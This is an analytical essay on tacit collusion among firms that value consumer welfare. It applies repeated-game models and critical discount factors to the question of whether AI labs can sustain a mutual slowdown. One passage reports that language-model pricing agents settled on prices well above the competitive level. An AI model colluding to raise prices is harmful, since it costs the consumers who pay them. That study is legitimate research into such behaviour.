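# Do rivals that care about the public find it harder to hold back together? Tacit collusion among socially concerned firms and slowdowns among AI labs

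## How rivals keep to a restraint without a contract

Economists use the term tacit collusion for rivals holding back output or effort without an enforceable contract, because each expects retaliation if it stops holding back. In the textbook case, two firms keep prices high by producing less than they profitably could. Economists have mostly studied tacit collusion as a harm to customers, and have mostly assumed that firms care only about profit. A smaller literature covers firms that also value their customers' welfare, and it is now useful outside competition policy. Suppose several AI labs agree to a mutual slowdown, in which each develops or releases more capable models later than it would alone, provided the others do too. If each lab also believes that AI will do people a great deal of good, does that belief make the agreement firmer or weaker?

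On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the essay that began it, opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A lab with that hope might be a more trustworthy partner in caution, or it might see every month of delay as a harm to patients. To find out which effect is stronger, we first need to know how rivals who care only about profit manage to hold back at all.

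### The one-period problem

In a simple model, two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision. The price falls one for one as their combined output rises, and every unit costs the same to make. The highest price any buyer would pay exceeds the unit cost by 1, a value chosen to keep the numbers simple. A firm that produces $q_1$ while its rival produces $q_2$ then earns $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2)$. This is the standard model of a cartel in economics courses, including MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on implicit cartels.

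The firms' combined profit is highest when they produce 1/2 in total. If they split this equally, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8. But a firm that expects its rival to produce 1/4 can earn more by producing 3/8. The extra output lowers the price, but the rival bears part of the loss, so the deviating firm's profit rises by an eighth, to 9/64. Since both firms can work this out, neither can rely on the other's restraint. In a single period, both expand until neither gains by changing its output, which happens when each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

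| Situation | Own output | Rival's output | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviating while the rival keeps the agreement | 3/8 | 1/4 | 9/64 (0.141) |
| Both keep the agreement | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) |
| Both compete | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Keeping the agreement while the rival deviates | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/32 (0.094) |

The ranking of the four profits matters more than their size. Both firms prefer joint restraint to open competition, but each has a reason to break the restraint, however much it benefits them both.

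### Repetition and the grim trigger

Suppose the same firms now compete repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each can base its output on what the other did before, so a firm tempted by the 9/64 has to consider how its rival will respond. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets two conditions for retaliation to deter deviation. The deviator must lose more from retaliation than it gains by deviating. The other firms must also want to retaliate after the deviation, because a firm won't be deterred by a threat it doesn't expect them to carry out.

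None of this requires the firms to talk. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) defines collusion as explicit when firms communicate about their joint strategy, and as tacit when each adapts its behaviour to the other's without explicit communication. The two differ greatly in law but much less in incentives. Antitrust law usually bans explicit cartels, so their members cannot sue a cheat and have to rely on retaliation, just as silent rivals do. Talking helps firms agree on terms, but it does not change what a firm gains by breaking them. The same incentives would apply to a slowdown that AI labs announced publicly, as long as no court or regulator enforced it.

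The simplest form of retaliation is the grim trigger strategy, in which a firm keeps to the agreement until someone deviates, then competes forever. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) used strategies of this kind to show that self-interested players can sustain restraint. The grim trigger meets the second condition because once everyone expects competition, competing is each firm's best reply, so no firm has to make a sacrifice to punish.

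Whether it meets the first condition depends on patience. The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight a firm puts on next period's payoff, from 0 to 1: a euro next period counts as $\delta$ euros now. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate $R$, and faces no risk, $\delta = 1/(1+R)$. Write $\pi^A$ for the payoff per period under the agreement, $\pi^D$ for the deviator's payoff and $\pi^N$ for the payoff under competition. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

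$$\pi^A(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\pi^A}{1-\delta}.$$

Deviating brings $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ in every later period. A firm therefore keeps the agreement if

$$\frac{\pi^A}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \;\geq\; \delta^* = \frac{\pi^D - \pi^A}{\pi^D - \pi^N}.$$

The threshold $\delta^*$ is the critical discount factor, the least weight on next period's payoff at which keeping the agreement beats deviating. A higher value means that the agreement is harder to sustain. In the example,

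$$\delta^* = \frac{9/64 - 1/8}{9/64 - 1/9} = \frac{9}{17} \approx 0.53.$$

Put another way, a firm that deviates trades a one-time gain of 1/64 for a loss of 1/72 (the gap between 1/8 and 1/9) in every later period. Anything that increases the gain or reduces the recurring loss makes the restraint more fragile.

A firm that cares only about profit can easily meet the threshold discount factor of 0.53, which corresponds to an interest rate of 89 per cent per period. A period is the time rivals need to notice a deviation and respond. If a deviator enjoys its gain for $T$ years, the condition becomes $\delta^T \geq 9/17$, where $\delta$ is now the annual discount factor. At 10 per cent interest a year, the condition holds until the delay passes six and a half years. Impatience alone is therefore a poor explanation of why rivals so often fail to hold back, though the low threshold depends heavily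 on the model's simplifying assumptions.

### What moves the threshold

The number of rivals is one such assumption. With $n$ firms in the same example, the threshold is $(n+1)^2/[(n+1)^2+4n]$, which is 0.57 for three firms and 0.61 for four, and approaches 1 as the number grows. It rises because each firm has a smaller share of the joint profit to protect and more of its rivals' business to take. The threshold rises faster when firms set prices instead of quantities, because a firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, and the price war that follows wipes out everyone's profit. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of $1 - 1/n$ for this case, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.75 for four.

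Detecting cheating matters at least as much. The example assumes that each firm sees exactly what the other produced. Ivaldi and colleagues also consider a case where price-setting firms see only their own sales, and demand vanishes at random in some periods. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it never retaliated, the rival could undercut it and blame the market, so the firms have to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, even if neither cheated. When demand vanishes with probability $\mu$, restraint requires $\delta \geq 1/[2(1-\mu)]$. At $\mu = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.63, compared with 0.5 when demand never vanishes. Above $\mu = 0.5$, no amount of patience is enough.

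Innovation also weakens restraint, because a firm that may soon make a drastic advance has less to gain from future collusion and less to fear from retaliation by rivals, who may no longer be able to hurt it. The repeated game described so far assumes that a firm that deviates always ends up competing with its rivals on equal terms again, which may not hold when technology moves fast.

When firms differ in patience, the least patient one limits how far they can hold back together. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents built on language models compete on price. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one of the pair pursued only immediate profit, prices were about 10 per cent above it.

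Two further changes work in favour of restraint. First, the firms can agree to less. The 9/17 applies to the full cut in output, from 1/3 to 1/4 each, and MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter shows that less patient firms can still sustain a milder one. Solving its condition for two firms gives a lowest sustainable output of $(9-5\delta)/[3(9-\delta)]$ each. At $\delta = 0.3$, well short of the threshold, the firms can hold output to about 0.287, a little over half of the full cut. (Price-setters selling identical goods have no such middle ground: below 0.5 they can sustain nothing.)

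Second, firms can punish more harshly than the grim trigger does. In a "carrot and stick" strategy, every firm floods the market for one period after a deviation, then returns to restraint. If any firm doesn't take part in the flooding, the punishment is repeated. When production is costless, this strategy lowers the threshold in the two-firm example from 9/17 to 1/8. When production has a cost, firms sell at a loss during the punishment, so the strategy depends on their willingness to take losses to preserve the agreement.

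### What the folk theorem does and does not promise

Friedman's result belongs to a family that game theorists call folk theorems. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version that covers any feasible set of payoffs that leaves every player better off than in some Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium that gives them those payoffs on average. The equilibrium is also "perfect", meaning that the players would want to carry out the punishments if a player deviated.

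As long as the agreement gives each rival a higher payoff than competition does, the numerator in the formula for the critical discount factor $\delta^*$ is smaller than the denominator. $\delta^*$ is then below 1, so rivals can always sustain the agreement if they are patient enough.

That makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Competing in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, because a firm that expects its rival to compete can do no better than compete itself. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory can identify the equilibria open to an industry but cannot predict which of them will emerge. Rivals also need to share an idea of what holding back means, and they may never settle on one even if they all want to hold back and could enforce the terms. When products differ, for example, it may be unclear whether a quality improvement or a Christmas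 promotion counts as a breach.

It also matters that the rivals don't know when their interaction will end. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest game with this conflict between joint and individual interest, cooperation breaks down if the players know exactly when the game will end. Nobody can punish a deviation in the last period, so both players deviate then. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin do not think this describes behaviour well, since anecdotal and experimental evidence suggests that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. They show that a small chance of facing an "irrational" opponent, one who would retaliate even against its own interest, can restore the equilibria of the endless game.

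The agreement also has to leave each player better off than competition would, *by that player's own measure*. This condition is easy to overlook when every player cares only about profit.

### Firms that also value their customers' welfare

The usual way to change the measure is through consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid €10 for a product and gets it for €6 has a surplus of €4. In the example above, where demand is a straight line, buyers' total surplus equals half the square of total output.

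A firm that cares about its customers then maximises

$$\text{profit} + \theta \times \text{consumer surplus},$$

where the consumer weight, $\theta$, is how much the firm counts one unit of consumer surplus relative to one unit of its own profit. At $\theta = 0$ it cares only about profit. At $\theta = 0.5$ it would give up €1 of profit to bring buyers €2 of surplus. Mota (2020), in *Essays on Collusion*, uses this objective with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the surplus in it belongs to every buyer in the market, the rival's customers included. For an AI lab, $\theta$ can stand in for belief in AI's benefits: it measures how much the lab cares about the good that its own models, and its competitors', do for the people who use them.

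The formula for the critical discount factor still applies, with the new payoffs in place of profits. But the critical discount factor for firms that care only about profit differs between models. In Mota's model, where unit costs rise with output, it is 16/31 (about 0.52) for two firms, instead of 9/17. A result for socially concerned firms is therefore informative only when compared with the profit-only result from the same model.

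At the quantities in the example, consumer surplus is 1/8 when both firms keep the agreement, 25/128 (about 0.20) when one of them deviates, and 2/9 (about 0.22) when they compete. If the quantities stayed fixed, a positive $\theta$ would therefore weaken the restraint, because the higher consumer surplus would make deviating more attractive and punishment less painful. But a firm with a positive $\theta$ would want a milder agreement and would compete harder if the agreement broke down, so all three payoffs in the formula would also change with the quantities.

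## Models in which all rivals care about consumers

Three papers analyze those changes for rivals that are equally concerned about customers, and all three find that this concern makes collusion harder to sustain. How much harder depends on what the firms agree to. If they choose the restraint that suits them best, given their concern, the critical discount factor hardly changes. If they have to keep to a fixed level of restraint, the factor rises steeply, and a fairly modest concern for customers makes the agreement impossible. The published results cover the first case, and the second follows from a short calculation in the same framework.

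### The three papers

The most general of the three models is in *Coordinated effects of corporate social responsibility* (Cunha and Mota, 2020), which is also a chapter of Mota's thesis. It builds on two earlier models that treat responsibility quite differently.

The older model is in Tzavara's working paper *On CSR and Collusion* (2008), where CSR stands for corporate social responsibility. As Cunha and Mota describe it, two firms sell identical goods and compete in quantities. Responsible conduct costs the firms money but raises the price that consumers will pay. Because the model treats responsibility as a feature of the product, it fits firms whose customers reward good conduct better than it fits firms that care about their customers.

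Tzavara finds that responsibility makes collusion harder, but a simple rise in demand and costs couldn't produce that result. In the linear example of the previous section, the threshold is 9/17 at any level of demand and unit cost, because changing either one scales all three payoffs in the same proportion. A fixed cost of good conduct doesn't change the threshold either, as long as a firm pays it whether it cooperates, deviates or competes. Responsibility moves the threshold only if it affects the three payoffs differently, for example if a deviator can also cut its spending on good conduct.

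Lambertini and Tampieri (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms' Ability to Collude*, model two firms that compete in quantities over an infinite horizon and give weight to consumer surplus in their own objectives. They find that this weight favours competition under both full collusion and partial collusion, where the firms hold back less than would suit them best. The firms also pollute, and a concern about pollution does not have the same effect. The analysis covers both the grim trigger and the harshest punishments the firms could credibly use.

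Cunha and Mota keep the consumer surplus term and let the two products differ. Each firm's costs rise with its output: producing $q$ units costs $q^2/2$, so every further unit costs more than the last. The firms agree on the outputs that maximise the sum of their two payoffs, concern for consumers included, and they punish with the grim trigger. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how closely the products compete. It is 1 for identical products, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for complements, which are worth more to a buyer who has both. When both firms have the same consumer weight $\theta$, the critical discount factor is

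$$\delta^* = \frac{[\gamma(\theta-1)+\theta-3]^2}{\gamma^2(\theta-1)^2+4\gamma(\theta-3)(\theta-1)+3(\theta-3)(\theta-2)}.$$

For identical products this reduces to

$$\delta^* = \frac{4(2-\theta)^2}{31-33\theta+8\theta^2}.$$

The threshold is 0.516 when the firms care only about profit, 0.545 when the weight $\theta$ is 0.5, and 0.560 when $\theta$ is 0.625. The series stops at $\theta = 0.625$ because firms with a higher weight would make losses under the agreement, and Cunha and Mota restrict the model to firms that don't operate like non-profit organisations.

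The published result is clear in direction but very small. A threshold of 0.516 corresponds to an interest rate of 94 per cent per period, and a threshold of 0.560 to one of 79 per cent. It's hard to think of a firm that would keep the agreement at the first threshold and break it at the second.

### Deriving the result with a constant unit cost

Cunha and Mota report that their results also hold when each unit costs the same to make. That version is simple enough to derive in full, and the derivation shows something that can't be seen from the threshold alone.

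The starting point is the previous section's two-firm example, which economists call a Cournot duopoly. The gap between the demand intercept (the highest price any buyer would pay) and the unit cost was 1 there and is now $A$. With the consumer surplus term added, firm 1 maximises

$$q_1(A - q_1 - q_2) + \frac{\theta}{2}(q_1+q_2)^2.$$

*Competition.* Firm 1 takes its rival's output as given and expands until a further unit adds nothing to its payoff:

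$$A - 2q_1 - q_2 + \theta(q_1+q_2) = 0.$$

Both firms face the same condition, so they produce the same amount:

$$q^N = \frac{A}{3-2\theta}, \qquad \pi^N = \frac{A^2}{(3-2\theta)^2}.$$

At $\theta = 0$, each firm produces $A/3$, the usual Cournot result, as in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012). A higher $\theta$ makes both firms produce more.

*Agreement.* The firms choose the total output $Q$ that maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each of them counts the same consumer surplus, so it enters the sum twice:

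$$Q(A-Q) + 2\cdot\frac{\theta}{2}Q^2 = AQ - (1-\theta)Q^2.$$

This is highest at $Q = A/[2(1-\theta)]$. Split equally, that gives

$$q^A = \frac{A}{4(1-\theta)}, \qquad \pi^A = \frac{A^2}{8(1-\theta)}.$$

*Deviation.* One firm keeps to $q^A$. The other puts that figure into its own condition, $A - 2q - q^A + \theta(q + q^A) = 0$, and solves for its best output:

$$q^D = \frac{3A}{4(2-\theta)}, \qquad \pi^D = \frac{9A^2}{32(2-\theta)} + \frac{\theta A^2}{32(1-\theta)^2}.$$

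The one-time gain from deviating and the loss in every later period are then

$$\pi^D - \pi^A = \frac{A^2(1-2\theta)^2}{32(2-\theta)(1-\theta)^2}, \qquad \pi^A - \pi^N = \frac{A^2(1-2\theta)^2}{8(1-\theta)(3-2\theta)^2}.$$

The critical discount factor is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The term $(1-2\theta)^2$ appears in both, so it cancels:

$$\delta^* = \frac{(3-2\theta)^2}{17-24\theta+8\theta^2}.$$

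At $\theta = 0$ this is 9/17, or 0.529, as before. It again rises only slightly, to 0.540 at $\theta = 0.2$ and toward 4/7, or 0.571, as $\theta$ approaches 0.5.

As $\theta$ approaches 0.5, however, the cancelled term $(1-2\theta)^2$ goes to zero, and so do the gain from deviating and the gain from having an agreement at all. When the firms care only about profit, the agreement raises each one's payoff 12.5 per cent above the competitive level. At $\theta = 0.2$ the improvement is 5.6 per cent, and at $\theta = 0.4$ it is 0.8 per cent. At $\theta = 0.5$ the firms produce the same amount and sell at cost with or without an agreement.

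The threshold stays almost flat because it is a ratio whose two parts shrink by nearly the same proportion. It compares the temptation to cheat with the value of the agreement, so it does not show whether the agreement is worth the trouble. Negotiating terms and monitoring a rival are costly, and at $\theta = 0.4$ a cost of 1 per cent of the competitive payoff would be enough to make the firms give up on an agreement whose critical discount factor makes it look about as stable as an ordinary cartel.

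This also corrects Cunha and Mota's explanation, which fits unrelated products but not identical ones. They write that concern for consumers widens both the payoff gap between deviating and cooperating and the one between cooperating and competing, and that collusion suffers because the first widens more. Both gaps do start at zero and grow when products are unrelated. But when products are identical, the payoffs in their own model imply that both gaps narrow until $\theta$ reaches 0.5, and the threshold rises because the penalty for cheating (the second gap) shrinks slightly faster than the reward (the first).

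### Harsher punishments

Could firms that care about their customers strengthen a weaker agreement by threatening a harsher punishment than the grim trigger, such as flooding the market after a deviation?

Rivals can hurt a firm that cares about consumers only up to a point, because the extra output that lowers its profit also raises consumer surplus, which the firm values. In the linear model, a rival cannot push the firm's payoff below $\theta A^2/2$ per period. This floor is zero for a firm that cares only about profit, but it is 36 per cent of the payoff under the agreement at $\theta = 0.1$ and 64 per cent at $\theta = 0.2$.

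The floor limits what any punishment can achieve. Suppose that a deviator could expect the worst possible payoff for ever. Keeping the agreement would still require

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+4(2-\theta)(1-\theta)},$$

which is 0.11 at $\theta = 0$ and approaches 0.25 as $\theta$ approaches 0.5. Very patient firms would not notice the difference. Still, the direction agrees with what Lambertini and Tampieri found for optimal punishments, and the reason is intuitive: it is hard to threaten a firm with an outcome that it half likes.

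### An agreement of fixed depth

In all the models so far, firms that care more about customers agree to hold back less. The cut in output they prefer, measured from the competitive level, is 25 per cent at $\theta = 0$, 19 per cent at $\theta = 0.2$ and 8 per cent at $\theta = 0.4$. The threshold moves so little because the agreed cut shrinks as their concern grows.

Agreements do not always adapt. A regulator, an earlier contract or a technical standard might fix the target, or the firms might have set it before their views changed. What happens then is a calculation from the standard model and not a published finding. Take $A = 1$ and hold each firm to 1/4, the output of a cartel that cares only about profit, whatever the value of $\theta$. The payoff from keeping the agreement is $(1+\theta)/8$. The gain from deviating becomes

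$$\pi^D - \pi^A = \frac{(1+2\theta)^2}{32(2-\theta)},$$

and the loss in every later period becomes

$$\pi^A - \pi^N = \frac{1+\theta}{8} - \frac{1}{(3-2\theta)^2}.$$

In this model, the temptation and severity effects both make the agreement harder to sustain. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.2, the gain from deviating more than doubles, from 0.016 to 0.034, because a deviator now values what its extra output does for customers (the temptation effect). The loss from punishment falls from 0.014 to 0.002, because the firm partly welcomes the low prices that competition brings (the severity effect). The severity effect is the more damaging of the two here. Together they raise the critical discount factor from 0.529 at $\theta = 0$ to 0.704 at $\theta = 0.1$ and 0.943 at $\theta = 0.2$. Above about $\theta = 0.22$, both firms prefer open competition to the agreement, so they cannot sustain it however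 patient they are.

The effect is large enough to matter in practice. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the cartel fails unless firms answer a deviation within six and a half years at $\theta = 0$, a little over three and a half years at $\theta = 0.1$, and about seven months at $\theta = 0.2$.

One might object that the target is unfair. Firms with a higher $\theta$ would produce more under competition, so an output of 1/4 demands a deeper cut from them: 35 per cent at $\theta = 0.2$, compared with 25 per cent at $\theta = 0$. This is true, and it accounts for part of the increase. To separate the two, suppose instead that the agreement asks each firm to produce a fraction $x$ less than it would under competition. The gain from deviating is then

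$$\frac{x^2}{2(2-\theta)},$$

and the loss in every later period is

$$\frac{x\,[(1-2\theta) - 2(1-\theta)x]}{(3-2\theta)^2}.$$

The table compares four agreements. In the first, the firms choose the cut that maximises their joint payoff.

| $\theta$ | Cut the firms prefer | 10 per cent cut | 25 per cent cut | Output of a profit-only cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.529 | 0.220 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
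| 0.1 | 0.534 | 0.250 | 0.596 | 0.704 |
| 0.2 | 0.540 | 0.299 | 0.701 | 0.943 |
| 0.3 | 0.548 | 0.395 | 0.894 | impossible |
| 0.4 | 0.558 | 0.654 | impossible | impossible |

Even with the fairer target, concern for consumers limits the cuts that firms can sustain. A cut of 25 per cent becomes impossible once $\theta$ passes one third. A cut of 10 per cent remains possible until $\theta$ reaches about 0.44, and for most of that range it is easier to sustain than a full cartel among firms that care only about profit.

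The pattern follows from the two formulas, in which the gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, whereas the loss from punishment grows roughly in proportion to the cut when it is small. If the agreed cut is small enough, the loss outweighs the gain for reasonably patient firms, as long as $\theta$ is below 0.5. The loss disappears when the cut reaches $(1-2\theta)/[2(1-\theta)]$, twice the cut that the firms would choose, so they cannot sustain a cut that large. This limit falls as firms care more about consumers, from 50 per cent for firms that care only about profit to 38 per cent at $\theta = 0.2$ and 17 per cent at $\theta = 0.4$.

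If AI labs negotiate a delay to suit themselves, their slowdown fits the first column. If they face a fixed cap on capabilities, set by someone with other priorities or by an estimate of what safety requires, the slowdown is closer to the last two columns.

### When coordinating means producing more

The value $\theta = 0.5$ recurs because, at that weight, one firm's extra output neither helps nor harms its rival. When a firm sells one more unit, the price falls, and its rival loses profit equal to the rival's own output, $q$. This loss is all that matters to a rival that cares only about profit, but one with a consumer weight of $\theta$ also values the benefit to customers. The lower price applies to everything that both firms sell, so customers gain $2q$, and the rival counts this as $2\theta q$. The net effect on the rival is $(2\theta - 1)q$, which is zero when $\theta = 0.5$.

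When $\theta$ is below 0.5, each firm's expansion hurts the other, so the two would like to restrain each other. At 0.5 the harm and the benefit cancel, and the firms have nothing to gain from an agreement. Above 0.5 each firm wants the other to expand, but a firm acting alone produces less than its rival would like, much as donors who count on each other to give contribute less than the others would like.

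In Cunha and Mota's model, identical products with $\theta$ between 0.5 and 0.625 fall into this region, where coordination raises output. At $\theta = 0.625$, their formulas give each firm an output of 0.40 under the agreement, 10 per cent more than the 0.364 under competition. A firm that cheats now cuts its output, to 0.358, rather than raising it, and leaves its rival to supply consumers. The critical discount factor is still well defined, at 0.560, but it now measures how hard it is to sustain an agreement to expand output.

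Cunha and Mota conclude that a cartel of firms that care enough about consumers can leave consumers better off than competition would. They recommend that competition authorities examine such cases individually, because a cartel of firms that care only a little still harms consumers.

In the version with a constant unit cost, this reversal begins exactly where price falls below cost, so only firms willing to lose money would ever reach it. With the rising costs in Cunha and Mota's model, there is a narrow band, from 0.5 to 0.625, in which firms can price at or below the cost of their last unit without making an overall loss, because their earlier units cost less to make. The band depends on that choice of cost curve. But whatever the curve, rivals who value a product's benefits highly enough have no common interest in holding it back, and if they coordinate at all, they'll coordinate on supplying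 more.

Product differentiation lowers the level of concern at which this happens. When the goods are imperfect substitutes, one firm's expansion takes less business from the other, so less concern for consumers is enough to offset that harm. The effects cancel at $\theta = \gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.5 for identical products, one third when $\gamma = 0.5$ and zero for unrelated products. With complements, coordinated firms produce more than competitors at any level of concern, because each firm's sales raise the other's.

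In Cunha and Mota's model, closer substitutes make collusion harder when $\theta$ is below the same expression, $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, and easier when $\theta$ is above it. Earlier work on firms that care only about profit concluded that quantity-setting rivals find collusion harder when their products are very close substitutes. Cunha and Mota's formula gives the same result at $\theta = 0$, where the threshold rises from 0.5 for unrelated products to 0.516 for identical ones. At $\theta = 0.5$, the threshold instead falls from 0.556 to 0.545.

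Cunha and Mota present this as new guidance on when collusion among responsible firms is stable, but its use is limited. For any given $\theta$ up to 0.5, the threshold is lowest at the degree of differentiation where the two effects cancel, so the most stable agreement would change nothing and has no value. As with the derivation above, the critical discount factor should be read alongside the size of the gain from coordinating. When both firms care equally, it never exceeds two thirds, and it gets that high only for complements.

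### What the models take for granted

All the calculations above assume two firms, which favours restraint. With $n$ firms, each expansion takes $q$ from every rival's profit and gives customers $nq$, so the effects cancel at $\theta = 1/n$. Four firms selling identical products would therefore gain nothing from an agreement at $\theta = 0.25$. The fixed target also becomes harder to sustain with more firms. If four firms in the linear model have to keep to the output of a cartel that cares only about profit, the critical discount factor rises from 0.61 at $\theta = 0$ to 0.84 at $\theta = 0.1$, and the agreement becomes impossible at about $\theta = 0.14$, compared with 0.22 for two firms.

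The limits Mota lists for the thesis include its restriction to two firms and its assumption that firms always aim for the agreement with the highest joint payoff. Other agreements might be easier to sustain, and the 10 per cent column in the table above supports this.

The straight-line demand curve affects the numerical results more than the argument. With a different curve, customers would gain a different amount of surplus from each extra unit, so agreements would fail at different values of $\theta$. But a fall in price would still transfer money from firms to buyers, and firms that value the buyers' gain would still mind the transfer less.

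A more serious simplification is that both firms know $\theta$ and neither can change it. In practice, a firm sees its rival's statements and output and has to guess the motive. If the rival expands, the firm cannot easily tell sincere concern for customers from ordinary cheating, since both raise output. If the rival cares more about customers than the firm believed when they set the terms, the firm will have agreed to a cut in output that the rival never had reason to keep.

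Firms may also choose their level of concern for strategic reasons. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied quantity-setting firms that choose their own weight on consumer surplus, and found that they choose a positive one. Being known to value consumers commits a firm to producing more, and a rival that expects this produces less. A stated concern for the public can therefore give a firm a competitive advantage. A firm that adopted it for that purpose might drop it once an agreement made it inconvenient, a possibility that models with a fixed $\theta$ exclude.

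Ohnishi (2026), in *Should partially cooperating firms care for consumers?*, combines that choice with a limited form of cooperation, in which each of two firms maximises its own profit plus a portion of its rival's. The firms first decide, independently, whether to include consumer surplus in their objectives. Any firm that does so then sets the weight it gives to consumer surplus, and both choose their outputs after seeing each other's earlier decisions. Ohnishi's firms hold back because they count part of their rival's profit as their own, rather than because they fear retaliation, as in the repeated game, so the model has no critical discount factor.

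The two concerns pull against each other in a simple way. If each firm in the linear model adds a share $\lambda$ of its rival's profit to its payoff, output under competition becomes

$$q^N = \frac{A}{3+\lambda-2\theta}.$$

If both firms give consumers a weight equal to half of $\lambda$, the cooperation disappears and each firm again produces $A/3$, as it would if both cared only about their own profit. So a modest concern for consumers undoes even cooperation that needs no enforcement, provided both firms share that concern. In Ohnishi's model, each firm decides for itself whether to care about consumers, so one may do so while the other does not.

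## Models in which only one rival cares about consumers

Two firms with the same costs and objective have little to negotiate, because they want the same cut in output and can split it evenly. If only one cares about consumers, it is no longer obvious what they would agree to or which would break the agreement first.

Each firm now has its own payoffs from keeping the agreement, deviating and competing, and so its own critical discount factor. Equally patient firms can sustain the agreement only if their shared discount factor is at least the higher of these two critical values. If it falls below that, the firm with the higher critical value is the first to deviate.

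### A bargain between a public firm and a private one

Economists have studied this case mainly through cartels that include a state-owned firm. Mota, Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2020), in *Welfare-Improving Mixed Collusion*, list several real examples. In one, Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks, the largest of them state-owned, €225 million in 2019 for exchanging commercial data.

Their model, which is also in Mota's thesis, has one public and one private firm selling identical products. Demand is linear, and producing $q$ units costs either firm $q^2/2$. The private firm maximises profit. The public firm gives a weight of $\mu$ to consumer surplus and $1-\mu$ to its own profit, which is equivalent to a consumer weight of $\theta = \mu/(1-\mu)$. At $\mu = 0.5$ it counts the two equally, so $\theta = 1$. The public firm can run at a loss, since the state can cover it.

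The firms set their quotas by Nash bargaining, which means they choose the outputs that maximise the product of their gains over what each would get by competing. Neither firm can end up worse off than under competition, and the outcome does not depend on the units in which each firm measures its payoff. This is useful because there is no natural way to convert a private firm's profit into the units of a public firm's mixed objective.

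| $\mu$ | $\theta$ | Private output, competing and agreed | Public output, competing and agreed | Private firm's threshold | Public firm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.27, 0.22 | 0.521 | 0.516 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.36, 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.34 | 0.762 | 0.697 |
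| 0.50 | 1 | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.10, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.38 | 0.504 | 0.733 |

The threshold for the agreement as a whole rises slowly from 0.516 to 0.550, jumps to 0.762, falls to 0.667 and climbs again to 0.733. The jump occurs because, when $\mu$ passes about 0.388, the firms switch from an ordinary cartel, in which both cut output, to an agreement in which the public firm cuts its output and the private firm raises its own.

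The switch is abrupt because the public firm has two conflicting reasons to care how much the private firm produces. The public firm sells at a higher price if the private firm produces little, but consumers pay less if the private firm produces a lot. An intermediate amount serves neither aim well, so the bargain moves straight from one extreme to the other.

Just past the switch, the agreement is fragile and barely benefits the public firm. At $\mu = 0.40$, the public firm's profit is about a fifth lower than under competition. It accepts the agreement because consumer surplus rises by 14 per cent, but its overall payoff rises by only 0.6 per cent. The private firm has to produce 0.30, when its most profitable response would be 0.22, and earns only 5 per cent more than under competition.

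### Moving output to the cheaper producer

With equal weights, $\mu = 0.5$, the public firm maximises its profit plus consumer surplus. Under competition it produces 1/2, the private firm produces 1/6, and the price is 1/3. The public firm's last unit costs 1/2 to make, so it sells that unit at a loss for the sake of consumers. The private firm's last unit costs only 1/6.

Under the agreement each firm produces 1/3. Total output stays at 2/3, so the price and consumer surplus don't change. The agreement shifts a sixth of a unit of production to the firm that can make it more cheaply, which lowers total costs from 5/36 to 4/36. The firms share the saving equally, and each one's profit rises by a third.

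| | Competing | Agreed | Deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm's output | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Private firm's profit | 9/216 | 12/216 | 16/216 |
| Public firm's output | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Public firm's profit plus consumer surplus | 19/72 | 20/72 | 22/72 |

The public firm gains 2/72 once by deviating and loses 1/72 in every later period, so its critical discount factor is 2/3. The private firm gains 4/216 and then loses 3/216 per period, so its critical discount factor is 4/7, or 0.571. The public firm is therefore more prone to break the agreement, although it does so for consumers' benefit and at a financial loss.

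The two firms also cheat in opposite directions. The public firm goes back to producing 1/2 while its partner is still producing 1/3, which oversupplies the market. The private firm cuts its output to 2/9, because the last unit of its 1/3 quota earns no profit and producing less raises the price of the rest.

Mota and colleagues point out that such a cartel can benefit consumers. Between $\mu = 0.388$ and $\mu = 0.5$, total output is higher under the agreement than under competition. But at $\mu = 0.6$, where the public firm cares more about consumers, the agreement cuts total output from 0.80 to 0.71 and consumer surplus by a fifth. The public firm accepts because it would make a heavy loss under competition and makes a small profit under the agreement.

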